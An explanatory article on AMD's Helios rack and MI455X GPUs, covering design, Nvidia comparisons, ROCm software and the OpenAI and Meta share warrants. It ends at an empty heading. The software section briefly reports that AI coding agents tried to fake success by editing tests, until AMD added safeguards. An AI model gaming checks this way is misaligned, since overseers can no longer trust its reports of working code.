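# AMD's Helios rack and the Instinct MI400 series: design, performance, the OpenAI deal and deliveries

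## What is Helios, and how does the rack work?

Helios is the first rack-scale AI system from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chip company. A rack-scale system is a full cabinet of processors that its maker designs and connects to work as one machine. Helios holds 72 Instinct MI455X graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and which AMD built to train and run AI models. The cabinet also contains 18 of AMD's EPYC server processors and its Pensando network cards. Liquid cooling removes most of the heat. AMD launched Helios in July 2026 (AMD, 2026). Its main rival is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which also connects 72 GPUs.

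On its product page, AMD calls Helios "a reference design, not a product for sale", meaning a blueprint from which server makers build racks under their own brands. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* adds that large customers can swap the networking, power delivery or management to suit their own buildings. Racks in service may therefore differ in detail from AMD's design.

### Why AI hardware comes by the rack

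A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the hardware has to read much of that list from memory and do arithmetic with it. The biggest models don't fit in a single GPU's memory, and some that do fit run too slowly on one GPU, so operators split them across many.

When a model is split across GPUs, they have to exchange data. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. If the experts are on different GPUs, a token's intermediate results have to travel to the GPUs that hold the right experts and back, layer after layer. Training adds more traffic because the GPUs must repeatedly combine the corrections they compute to the weights. Slow links leave the GPUs' expensive arithmetic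 units idle.

Systems with AMD's previous-generation MI355X linked 8 GPUs, compared with 72 in Helios (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026, *AMD's Instinct MI455X*). According to StorageReview, each MI355X exchanged data with the other seven at 1.08 terabytes per second (TB/s), counting both directions, but had only a 400-gigabit connection, or 0.1 TB/s on the same count, to anything outside the server. A model that needed more than eight GPUs therefore faced a tenfold drop in speed when data moved between servers. Helios also has slower connections outside its group of linked GPUs, but a model needs them only if it uses more than 72 GPUs.

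Engineers call the fast links inside that edge the scale-up network, and the slower links that join one rack to others the scale-out network.

### The MI400 names

AMD's product names for this generation are easy to mix up, and one of them has two meanings.

| Name | What it is | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| MI400 series | The whole 2026 family of data-centre GPUs | varies |
| MI455X | The main Helios GPU, for the largest AI models | 432 GB |
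| MI450X | A second Helios GPU with less memory | 288 GB |
| MI440X | A part for eight-GPU servers on a company's own premises | – |
| MI430X | A part for scientific computing and government-backed "sovereign" AI | 432 GB |
| MI450 series | AMD's contract name for the MI400-series GPUs that go into Helios | varies |

The term "MI450 series" causes most of the confusion. AMD uses it in its customer agreements, and before the launch some of the press used it for the 432 GB chip, as TweakTown's *AMD's confirms Instinct MI400 series AI GPUs drop in 2026* did. The MI450X, a specific chip with less memory, arrived only on 12 November 2026. A customer who signed for "MI450 series" GPUs did not necessarily order the MI450X.

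According to *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026), the MI450X has the same computing power, memory bandwidth and network links as the MI455X, and AMD has not disclosed a price or shipping date for it. The MI450X has eight stacks of memory instead of twelve, so each stack has to deliver about 2.9 TB/s instead of 1.9 to reach the same total bandwidth. AMD is presumably buying fewer but faster memory parts.

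AMD showed the MI440X at the CES trade show, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators*, and NAND Research still includes it in the MI400 series. But when AMD (2026) launched the series in July, its announcement named only the MI455X and the MI430X.

The MI430X is much faster than the MI455X at the 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) needed to simulate weather or nuclear reactions. It reaches 288 trillion of these calculations a second, against 5 trillion for the MI455X. At the less precise 4-bit arithmetic that AI models can use, Peddie puts the MI430X at less than a quarter of the MI455X's speed. AMD expects the MI430X to be available in 2027, and several public supercomputers will use it.

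### Inside the MI455X

Each GPU is a package of many pieces of silicon, called dies. In CDNA 5, the fifth generation of AMD's data-centre GPU architecture, eight compute dies do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on its 2-nanometre process. They sit in groups of four on top of two larger base dies, which hold the cache (a small, very fast memory) and the wiring between parts. Two more dies handle connections outside the package. TSMC makes the base and connection dies, which would benefit less from the newest transistors, on its older 3-nanometre process. StorageReview reports that the package has 320 billion transistors and is the largest chip yet built with TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging, which joins the base dies, connection dies and memory side by side.

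The chip's headline speed is about 40 petaflops at FP4. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and FP4 is a format that stores each number in only 4 bits, which makes arithmetic fast but coarse. Cozma and colleagues give enough detail to reproduce the figure. The chip has 256 processing blocks, each with four matrix units, and each matrix unit performs 8,192 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle at FP4. If each step counts as two calculations, a block does 65,536 per cycle. At 2.4 billion cycles a second, the 256 blocks together reach about 40.3 petaflops. The speed at 8 bits (FP8) is half that. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that every unit is busy on every cycle, and real programs fall well short of that.

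Twelve stacks of HBM4 surround the base dies. HBM4 is the fourth main generation of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the GPU. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) gives 36 GB per stack, for a total of 432 GB, 50% more than the MI355X. Bandwidth, the rate at which the GPU can read that memory, rose 2.9 times, from 8 to 23.3 TB/s. ServeTheHome points out that bandwidth usually grows more slowly than computing power from one generation to the next. In the MI455X, bandwidth grew faster for most number formats, since computing power only about doubled. The exceptions are FP4 and FP8, where peak speed quadrupled.

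AMD's final specification gives each GPU 23.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth. An earlier Helios brochure gave 19.6 TB/s, with a footnote marking it as an engineering projection, and 2025 coverage such as CRN's *AMD Packs 432 GB Of HBM4 Into Instinct MI400 GPUs* used the same figure. The final number is 19% higher, so comparisons that use 19.6 TB/s are out of date.

Generating text consists largely of reading the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. At 23.3 TB/s, an MI455X can read its whole 432 GB in about 19 milliseconds. If weights filled the memory and each new token needed all of them, the GPU could generate at most 54 tokens a second for each user, however fast its arithmetic. Operators increase the total output by serving many users at once, so that each read of the weights yields a token for every user.

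### From one GPU to the other 71

The scale-up network lets any GPU in the rack read and write the memory of any other. AMD uses UALink, an open protocol from an industry consortium, and runs it over Ethernet, the usual networking standard in offices and data centres. The combination is called UALink over Ethernet, or UALoE.

Suppose a program on GPU 1 reads a number stored in the memory of GPU 50. It uses the same kind of load instruction as it would for local memory. Because the address belongs to another GPU, the hardware wraps the request in an Ethernet frame, a small labelled packet, and sends it over a link to a switch. The switch looks up the label in a fixed table and forwards the frame directly to GPU 50, which unwraps it, reads its memory and returns the data the same way. For large transfers, dedicated copying engines on the chip split the data into pieces and spread them across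 all available links.

Each GPU has 36 links, and each link carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction. That adds up to 14,400 gigabits per second, or 1.8 TB/s, each way, which AMD quotes as 3.6 TB/s by adding the two directions. Each GPU has three links to each of the rack's 12 switches, so it can reach any other GPU through exactly one switch. AMD calls this a single-hop network. Software therefore doesn't need to account for which GPUs are neighbours.

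The switch chips are Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which large data centres also buy for their general networks. Ethernet was not made for this job, and a congested switch can drop frames. In Helios, a switch whose queue fills up signals the sender to pause, and the hardware resends anything that still goes missing. Whether that is good enough is disputed. Before the launch, Shilov (2026) warned in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that Ethernet's drawbacks could hold the system back.

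With thousands of copper connections in one cabinet, something will often be broken, but the links are spread evenly, which limits the damage. According to AMD's design figures, a GPU loses about 3% of its scale-up bandwidth (1 in 36) if one link fails, about 8% (1 in 12) if a switch fails, and about 17% if a whole tray with two switches fails. Traffic reroutes and the job continues. Losing a tray of GPUs is worse, because part of the model is lost with it and the job has to restart from its last saved state. Operators can divide the rack into isolated groups of trays, which AMD calls virtual pods, so that such a crash stops only one customer's work.

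### Out to other racks

Clusters for training the largest models contain many racks, and traffic between racks goes through AMD's Pensando "Vulcano" network cards. Each GPU has three cards, each with one 800-gigabit Ethernet port. Together they give the GPU 2,400 gigabits per second, or 0.3 TB/s, in each direction, which is a sixth of its bandwidth inside the rack. Programmers still have to plan around the slower links between racks, and they try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data within one rack.

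AMD's documents differ on how these cards connect. In a July brochure, AMD (2026) describes the Vulcano card as connecting to the host over PCIe, the standard slot for add-in cards, but AMD's specification page for the GPU lists UALink for scale-out traffic. StorageReview reports that the GPU supports either two cards over PCIe or three over UALink and that Helios ships with three, which probably explains the difference. Those three cards connect directly to the GPU, and data bound for another rack never passes through the server processor.

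Each of the 18 compute trays holds four GPUs and one sixth-generation EPYC server processor, code-named "Venice", which runs the operating system, prepares data and assigns jobs to the GPUs. AMD's reference tray uses a 96-core version that reaches 5 GHz, with 1 TB of ordinary memory, but customers can fit any other Venice chip, up to 256 cores. The link between the processor and each GPU has a comparatively low bandwidth of 0.256 TB/s, counting both directions. A separate Pensando card, "Salina", connects the tray to the general data-centre network, which carries users' requests and stored files.

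### Cabinet, cooling and power

Helios uses an unusually large cabinet, 1.2 metres wide and 1.3 metres deep. It follows Open Rack Wide, a format that Meta introduced through the Open Compute Project, an industry group whose members share data-centre hardware designs. AMD worked with Meta on the format and is the first to adopt it. The group's earlier racks were half as wide and meant for general-purpose servers. The new format has room for wider trays, thicker power supply lines and coolant pipes.

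The GPUs sit in two banks of nine trays, with the six switch trays stacked between them to keep the copper cables short. Those cables run through four cartridges at the back, and each tray connects to power, data and coolant as it slides in. A technician can pull out one tray, which weighs around 170 pounds (77 kg), without draining the coolant loop or shutting down the other 23.

StorageReview puts the power draw of a full rack at 225 to 245 kilowatts, depending on the workload. Most of that goes to the 72 GPUs. AMD's July brochure lists a maximum of 2,500 watts for each, compared with 1,400 for the MI355X, so together they would draw 180 kilowatts at full load. ServeTheHome sees the GPUs' heat as one reason why a tray holds only four. Air alone could not cool the rack, so about 385 litres of coolant flow through it each minute and, by AMD's estimate, remove 89% of the heat. The room's air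 conditioning has to remove the other 11%, which is up to 27 kilowatts.

Companies now state the largest AI orders in gigawatts of equipment instead of numbers of chips, and rack power helps convert those figures into racks and GPUs. At 225 to 245 kilowatts per rack, one gigawatt would power 4,100 to 4,400 Helios racks, or roughly 300,000 GPUs. The actual number depends on whether the contract's gigawatt includes cooling and other building loads.

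### What the rack adds up to

AMD's rack figures are the GPU figures times 72.

| | One MI455X | 72 in a rack |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 memory | 432 GB | 31.1 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 1.68 PB/s |
| Peak FP4 | 40.26 petaflops | 2.9 exaflops |
| Peak FP8 | 20.13 petaflops | 1.45 exaflops |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 3.6 TB/s | 259 TB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth, both directions | 0.6 TB/s | 43 TB/s |

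An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, and a petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes (TB). AMD sometimes rounds the memory bandwidth from 1.67 PB/s to 1.7 PB/s, and it rounds the scale-up total to 260 TB/s.

A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, would take up about 1 TB of the rack's 31 TB of memory. The weights themselves fill 1,000 GB. AMD's variety of FP4 also stores a shared 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which adds about 6% and brings the total to 1,063 GB. Three MI455X GPUs can hold that with 233 GB to spare, while the MI450X, with 288 GB per GPU, would require four.

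So the weights alone do not require 72 GPUs, or even a full tray. One reason to use more is speed. Four MI455Xs sharing this model would each need about 11 milliseconds to read their part of the weights once. Spreading the weights over the whole rack cuts that to 0.6 milliseconds, though the extra traffic between GPUs offsets some of the gain.

The other reason is that every user needs a separate KV cache (for "keys and values"). This is where the model stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far, to avoid computing them again. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and its size per token varies a great deal between models. At 100 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, would take 10 GB.

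A tray of four MI455Xs has 1,728 GB of memory. Loading the weights leaves 665 GB, enough for 66 such conversations at once. A tray of four MI450Xs has only 89 GB left, enough for 8. The MI455X tray has 50% more memory but can hold about eight times as many conversations, because the weights take up the same amount of memory on both trays. The advantage shrinks when one copy of the model is spread across more chips. A full rack of MI455Xs can hold about 3,000 conversations, compared with 1,970 for MI450Xs, which is close to the 50% difference in memory. An operator who runs one copy of a model per rack therefore has much less reason to pay for the MI455X than one who runs a copy on every tray.

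## How does Helios compare with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72?

On paper, Helios has more GPU memory and faster links than the Vera Rubin NVL72. Which rack has more computing power depends on which of Nvidia's two FP4 figures one uses. Both racks have 72 GPUs, so their ratios are the same per rack and per GPU. The Nvidia column comes from Nvidia's current product page, and all speeds are theoretical peaks.

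| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Helios against Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (HBM4) | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | 50% more |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,678 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | 20% more |
| FP4, Nvidia's training figure | 2,899 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops | 15% more |
| FP4, Nvidia's inference figure | 2,899 petaflops | 3,600 petaflops | 19% less |
| FP8 | 1,449 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops | 15% more |
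| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 259 TB/s | 216 TB/s | 20% more |
| Scale-out bandwidth, both directions | 43.2 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | 33% more |

AMD's lead in memory bandwidth and scale-up bandwidth has grown since the launch because Nvidia lowered its figures. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists the earlier figures as 1,580 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 260 TB/s for NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up network. Helios was only 6% ahead of those figures on memory bandwidth and level on scale-up bandwidth.

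Memory supply probably explains the first change. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks of HBM4 and the MI455X has twelve, so each of Rubin's stacks has to run faster. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected early Rubin GPUs to reach about 20 TB/s instead of the planned 22 because memory makers were struggling to reach the speeds Nvidia wanted. In July, *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reported that the suppliers had solved the problem, but Nvidia's page now lists 19.2 TB/s.

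Helios's lead in scale-out bandwidth is less certain because the 43.2 TB/s figure requires three network cards per GPU, and Shan and colleagues expect most customers to install two. That would reduce the total to 28.8 TB/s, 11% below Nvidia's figure.

Nvidia is also ahead in the memory attached to the server processors, which the table leaves out. The NVL72's 36 Vera processors can carry up to 54 TB, and they exchange data with the GPUs at 0.9 TB/s per GPU. AMD's reference design has 18 TB, connected by links of 0.256 TB/s. Operators can move the KV caches of paused conversations into this memory and fetch them when the user returns, so the NVL72 can partly make up for its smaller GPU memory. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD had planned to attach up to 1 TB of such memory to each GPU but dropped the plan, probably because memory was scarce.

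For a buyer with a fixed electricity supply, performance per megawatt matters more than performance per rack. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt data centre. At 225 to 245 kilowatts per Helios rack, the same power would run 29,000 to 32,000 MI455Xs. Their total FP4 computing power would be 8 to 16% lower than the Rubins', even on Nvidia's lower figure. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's count assumes a data centre built to its own design, while the Helios power range covers only the racks.

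### The claim of 15% more compute

AMD (2026) claimed in its launch announcement that it had 15% more peak FP4 performance than its leading competitor. A footnote specifies Nvidia's figure as "NVFP4 Dense", which is the training figure of 35 petaflops per GPU. AMD's figure of 40.26 petaflops is 15% higher.

Nvidia lists 50 petaflops per GPU for inference, or running a finished model, and labels the figure "sparse". A dense figure counts only the multiplications a chip carries out, while a sparse figure also counts those it can skip when some of the numbers are zero. The MI455X is 19% slower when compared with the 50-petaflop figure.

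AMD's choice is fairer because its own figure is also dense. But a buyer who mainly runs trained models may get some of the extra speed that Nvidia advertises. How much depends on the model and the software.

Helios and the NVL72 each have 72 GPUs, so a compute lead per GPU must also hold for the whole rack. The press article *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* (Amir, 2026) says in its full title that the compute lead holds only at the GPU level, probably because it switches from Nvidia's dense figure for the GPU to its sparse figure for the rack. AMD's Helios brochure makes the 15% claim for the whole rack as well.

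Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores a scaling factor for every 16 numbers, twice as many as AMD's format, MXFP4. Shan and colleagues describe NVFP4 as more accurate but say it has more overhead. They also found that the MI455X can run NVFP4 directly, which its predecessor could not, so customers should be able to use models that developers have already converted to Nvidia's format.

Both companies quote dense figures for FP8, so that comparison doesn't have this ambiguity, and Helios leads by the same 15%. AMD claims a 26% lead in 16-bit arithmetic.

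Shan and colleagues consider these leads small, given how much more silicon AMD puts into each package and its newer manufacturing process. They attribute this to AMD's weaker GPU design. Rubin's matrix units also have a 3-bit mode for compressed weights, which the MI455X lacks. This mode could reduce how much data the GPU reads from memory.

### The October 2026 test

The best evidence so far of how fast Helios runs a real model comes from AMD's performance lab. In October 2026, the lab measured 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on an MI455X system running DeepSeek-R1, a large open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

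According to Peddie, AMD configured the test like the Offline scenario of MLPerf Inference, the industry's standard benchmark for running AI models. It compared the result with Nvidia's published result for the Vera Rubin NVL72 in the Closed division of version 6.1, where all participants run the same model under common rules. AMD claims up to 30% higher throughput, which implies about 16,400 tokens per second for each Rubin GPU. If all 72 GPUs in a Helios rack sustained the rate AMD reported, the rack would produce 1.54 million tokens per second.

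AMD did not submit the result to MLPerf, which requires submitters to disclose their setup and let other participants examine it before publication. AMD chose the settings and date itself. Peddie advises buyers to compare the number formats, system configurations and software versions on both sides before drawing conclusions about a live service.

MLPerf's Offline scenario gives the system all its requests at once and measures only total output. Principled Technologies explains that MLPerf has two other scenarios, which limit response time. Server is for real-time uses such as chatbots, and Interactive has stricter limits. A system that leads in one scenario may not lead in another. For example, XPU.pub reports that the MI455X's gain over AMD's MI355X on one DeepSeek model ranges from 4 to 34 times and is largest where each user gets the fastest replies.

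The size of Helios's lead over Nvidia is a little surprising. *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026), ServerNews' report on the announcement, links the result to Helios's higher memory bandwidth and scale-up bandwidth, but Helios leads by only about 20% on each, and by 15% on dense compute.

Memory capacity could plausibly explain the rest of the gap. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 356 GB in AMD's FP4 format. One MI455X can hold them with about 75 GB to spare, but a Rubin GPU has only 288 GB. Even when many GPUs share the weights, the extra memory lets each GPU work on more requests at once, which raises the total output that Offline measures. Differences in tuning or settings could also explain part of the gap.

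As of early December 2026, no independent lab or customer appears to have published a comparable Helios result.

### Tokens per dollar and the price of a rack

AMD's other 30% claim, "up to 30% more tokens per dollar", dates from the July launch and is unrelated to the October test. AMD modelled Helios running Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output per request. Nvidia uses the same workload for the cost estimates on its product page, and AMD used Nvidia's own modelled figures for Nvidia's system. AMD combined the estimates for low, medium and high speeds per user, then factored in the projected hourly cost of each GPU.

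The claim therefore depends on modelled speeds and forecast prices. The advantage in tokens per dollar is the throughput ratio divided by the price ratio. If a Helios GPU produces 15% more tokens than a Rubin GPU, it must cost about 12% less per hour to reach a 30% advantage. If the two are equally fast, it must cost 23% less. Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that AMD's model gives Helios "double-digit gains" in tokens per GPU. Unless that gain is close to 30%, part of the claimed advantage comes from the price forecast.

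AMD has not published a price for Helios. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, reported $5 million to $5.5 million per rack, or $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack's other equipment. If Helios sells at that price and produces 15% more tokens per rack than an NVL72, the NVL72 would have to cost $5.7 million to $6.2 million for AMD's claim to hold, excluding running costs. If a buyer can get an NVL72 for less, the benefit of choosing Helios would be smaller than AMD claims.

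The reported price also implies a minimum cost per token. Spread over five years of continuous use, it comes to $1.59 to $1.74 per GPU per hour, and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about 26 cents. At the speed AMD measured in October, a GPU produces 77 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens would cost about 2.5 cents. Real services cost considerably more, because they rarely run at full throughput and their operators also pay for buildings, staff and financing. The calculation is different for OpenAI and Meta because AMD has granted both share warrants.

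### The dispute over Ethernet

Nvidia designs its own switches for the links inside the rack, while AMD uses Broadcom's general-purpose Ethernet switches. Shilov warned in June that this could hamper performance. The technical concern is mostly about delay rather than bandwidth, where Helios is now ahead.

A GPU that needs data from another GPU's memory has to wait for it to arrive. General-purpose Ethernet switches usually take longer to forward a message than switches built only for GPU traffic, and the addressing information in each Ethernet frame takes up part of the link's bandwidth. Neither matters much for large transfers, but mixture-of-experts models send many small messages, and the delays add up. The delays matter most when users want very fast replies, because operators then run fewer requests at once, so the GPUs have less other work to do while they wait.

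Shan and colleagues focus on cost and complexity. Each Broadcom switch has 512 lanes, but a 72-GPU rack can use only 432 of them evenly, so 16% of the capacity is unused. Nvidia sized its switch for 72 GPUs, so it uses all of the capacity. AMD's chips also have trouble driving signals through the copper cables at the back of the rack. Up to 85% of the links therefore need retimers, small chips that clean up and resend the signal, while Nvidia's copper links need none. The retimers add more than 550 chips per rack, which increase cost, draw power and need individual tuning during assembly.

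In its July brochure, AMD presents Ethernet as an advantage, pointing to the rack's shared memory and automatic rerouting, and argues that customers avoid dependence on one company's proprietary network. The last argument is weaker for now because, according to Shan and colleagues, Broadcom is the only company shipping a suitable switch. Helios buyers therefore depend on Broadcom, much as NVL72 buyers depend on Nvidia. Switches made specifically for UALink are on the way but were not ready in time for Helios.

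None of this evidence settles the objection about delay. Neither AMD's brochure nor Nvidia's product page gives a delay figure for the links. The October test is little help, because MLPerf's Offline scenario sets no limit on response time. A result in the Interactive scenario would be much better evidence.

### Software

How close a GPU gets to its peak speed depends heavily on its kernels, the small programs that carry out each step of a model's arithmetic. Engineers have to tune kernels for each type of chip. Nvidia and outside developers have spent years doing this for Nvidia's CUDA platform, while much less of this work has gone into ROCm, AMD's open alternative.

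AMD (2026) reported in June that software changes had made the MI355X more than 100 times faster on the DeepSeek V4 model in less than a month. The first people to run the model on AMD's chips therefore got under 1% of the speed the same hardware soon reached.

Shan and colleagues use ROCm every day and say they report more bugs in it than anyone else. Their firm once thought AMD had no chance of catching up with Nvidia. By July 2026 they saw "a great chance of success" if AMD fixed Helios's production problems and gave its programmers enough GPUs to test on. They estimate that AMD's stable development clusters amount to less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

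The MI455X uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to rewrite and retest many kernels. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, is similar to its predecessor. The MI455X's design is closer to Nvidia's than earlier AMD GPUs were, and XPU.pub expects this to make switching easier for developers.

When Helios launched, much of its software support was unfinished. Support for the MI455X in PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models, depended on a version of ROCm that AMD had not yet released. AMD also missed its July target for nightly tests of the chip with vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for serving models, and moved the target to October.

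The most serious gap was in wide expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts over many GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each of its mixture-of-experts layers. Each GPU holds 32 of them when the layer is spread over 8 GPUs, but 4 when it is spread over 64, which frees memory for more users. Nvidia has reported up to 2.28 times more output per GPU from this technique on an earlier 72-GPU rack. The technique is one of the main reasons to buy a rack-scale system, and in July Shan and colleagues found no working version for Helios in any of the public software they examined. The October result suggests that AMD has since got at least one large model running well, but it doesn't show whether customers can match AMD's lab results with the public software.

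A fast system also has to give correct answers. On AMD's existing GPUs, Shan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's score on a set of school maths problems fell from about 94% to 80% when the system handled 64 requests at once, but stayed at 94% at other loads. With an earlier form of the bug, the model wrote fluent text but scored zero. AMD fixed that form in June but declined to prioritise the rest.

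AMD is counting on AI agents to do much of the missing work. At the launch it announced ROCm.ai, a set of tools with which coding agents write and tune kernels. In one case, an agent's rewrite made a model run about 22% faster on the MI355X. AMD had to add safeguards to stop agents from faking success by editing the tests. Because most of AMD's kernels and its compiler are open source, agents can inspect and change more of the code, which Shan and colleagues consider an advantage over Nvidia.

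Customers' accounts are encouraging but limited. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference system working on AMD hardware. Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X because of unreliable memory and poor software, according to Shan and colleagues, and skipped the next two generations, but it has now committed to Helios. Both companies can write and repair their own software. A smaller buyer that relies on vLLM or SGLang as released is more exposed to the gaps in ROCm.

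## What did AMD and OpenAI agree, and how do the share warrants work?

On 6 October 2025, AMD (2025) and OpenAI (2025) announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years and several chip generations. They planned to start deploying the first gigawatt, of MI450-series GPUs, in the second half of 2026. As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each if it buys enough GPUs and AMD's share price rises far enough.

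OpenAI has made a binding commitment to buy only the first of the deal's 6 gigawatts, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice of the deal that AMD filed with the US securities regulator. The warrant gives OpenAI an incentive to buy the other five.

Hardware purchases by OpenAI, its affiliates or authorised third parties all count towards the warrant. A cloud company could therefore buy the racks and rent them to OpenAI, and OpenAI would still earn the shares.

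### How much hardware is a gigawatt?

AMD's filing doesn't explain how to measure a gigawatt of GPUs. The earlier estimate of 4,100 to 4,400 Helios racks assumes that the gigawatt covers complete racks, but it could also cover the GPUs alone or the whole data centre.

| What the gigawatt covers | Power per rack | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPUs alone, at 2.5 kilowatts each | 180 kW | 5,600 | 400,000 |
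| Complete racks | 225–245 kW | 4,100–4,400 | 294,000–320,000 |
| The whole data centre, assuming 20% extra for cooling and other loads | 270–294 kW | 3,400–3,700 | 245,000–267,000 |

If the 6 gigawatts covers complete racks, it would be enough for about 24,500 to 26,700 racks with 1.8 to 1.9 million GPUs, assuming OpenAI buys only the current design. Later generations will probably draw more power per GPU, so the real number of GPUs is likely to be lower.

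When AMD announced the deal, its chief financial officer, Jean Hu, expected "tens of billions of dollars in revenue" from it. A month later, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call, AMD saw potential for well over $100 billion over the next few years.

The higher figure is plausible at the reported Helios price of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack. One gigawatt of complete racks would cost $20 billion to $24 billion, and six gigawatts would cost $122 billion to $147 billion. AMD would receive less than that, because part of the money would go to the companies that build the racks.

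### How OpenAI earns the shares

The warrant is divided into blocks of shares, called tranches. A tranche vests when OpenAI has bought enough GPUs and AMD's shares have reached a target price. OpenAI must then meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can buy the shares in that tranche, which is called exercising the warrant.

According to AMD's filing, the first tranche vests only after AMD has delivered the whole first gigawatt, or roughly 4,000 racks. Press reports have differed on whether the first shipment of GPUs is enough. The full 160 million shares vest only if purchases reach 6 gigawatts.

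The share-price targets rise to $600 for the final tranche. The earlier targets and the size of each tranche are secret because AMD blacked out the vesting schedule in the public copy of the warrant. AMD also blacked out the technical and commercial conditions, which its announcement describes only as milestones OpenAI must reach to make large AMD deployments possible. The filing mentions separate "stock performance thresholds" without explaining them.

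AMD has not disclosed how long its shares must stay at a target price. The warrant uses a five-day average price to value shares when OpenAI exercises it and a ten-day average to adjust for dividends, but neither rule applies to the targets.

The missing detail matters because AMD's share price has already been above $600. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reported on 7 October 2026 that the shares had recently passed that level, taking AMD's market value above $1 trillion. They then fell, closing at $504.80 on 30 October and $466.84 on 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). The next day they closed at about $484.

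AMD may already have met the final price target if one day above $600 is enough, but it probably hasn't if the contract requires an average over several months. Either way, the final tranche can't vest until purchases reach 6 gigawatts.

OpenAI can pay the one-cent price in cash or give up a few of its shares instead. In the second case, the number of shares it receives is

X = Y × (A − B) / A

where Y is the number of shares it could have bought for cash, A is the average market price over the previous five trading days and B is the one-cent price. At an average of $484, OpenAI would give up about 3,300 of its 160 million shares and pay nothing.

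OpenAI cannot vote the shares or receive dividends on them until it exercises the warrant. Afterwards it can sell them on the open market, but it needs AMD's consent to sell them directly to companies on a confidential list.

The warrant expires on 5 October 2030. OpenAI loses any shares that have not vested by then, and any vested shares for which it has not met the technical and commercial conditions. It would also lose these shares if AMD ended the supply agreement early because OpenAI had breached it. To earn all the shares, OpenAI and its partners would have to buy 6 gigawatts in about four years, an average of 1.5 gigawatts a year.

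### Meta's warrant

Meta received a similar warrant in February 2026. The terms below come from AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and the earlier filing on OpenAI.

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Date issued | 5 October 2025 | 23 February 2026 |
| Maximum shares | 160 million | 160 million |
| Price per share | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Binding purchase | First gigawatt | First "gigawatt equivalent" |
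| First tranche vests | After delivery of the first gigawatt | On shipment of the first gigawatt equivalent |
| Purchases needed for all shares | 6 gigawatts | 6 gigawatt equivalent |
| Highest share-price target | $600 | $600 |
| Third-party purchases | Count | Count if they are only for Meta's benefit |
| Expiry | 5 October 2030 | 23 February 2031 |

AMD doesn't explain "gigawatt equivalent" in the filing. The difference between delivery and shipment could let Meta's first tranche vest slightly earlier at the same pace of production.

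Estimates of Meta's spending are much lower than what AMD hopes OpenAI will spend, although both deals cover up to 6 gigawatts. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of up to $60 billion over five years for Meta. That figure may count only the chips, or leave out purchases after the fifth year.

### What the shares are worth

Exercising a full warrant costs $1.6 million. At $484 a share, its 160 million shares would be worth about $77 billion, and the shares under both warrants about $155 billion. These values change quickly with AMD's share price. By 24 November, Scott (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, put each warrant's shares at $72.6 billion, which implies a price of about $454.

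AMD would create new shares for OpenAI and Meta, which would dilute its existing shareholders, leaving them with a smaller part of the company. AMD had 1,631 million shares outstanding in late April 2026 (AMD, 2026). If OpenAI earned all 160 million of its shares, the total would rise to 1,791 million and OpenAI would own 8.9%. If Meta also earned all its shares, the total would be 1,951 million, and the two customers would together own 16.4%.

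AMD's total value would have to rise by about 10% to offset the dilution from OpenAI's warrant, or by about 20% to offset the dilution from both warrants. For example, suppose AMD is worth $800 billion and has 1,631 million shares, so each share is worth about $490. If AMD issues 320 million more shares for almost nothing and its total value stays the same, each share falls to about $410. AMD would have to be worth about $957 billion to bring the price back to $490.

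### The $1.1 billion charge

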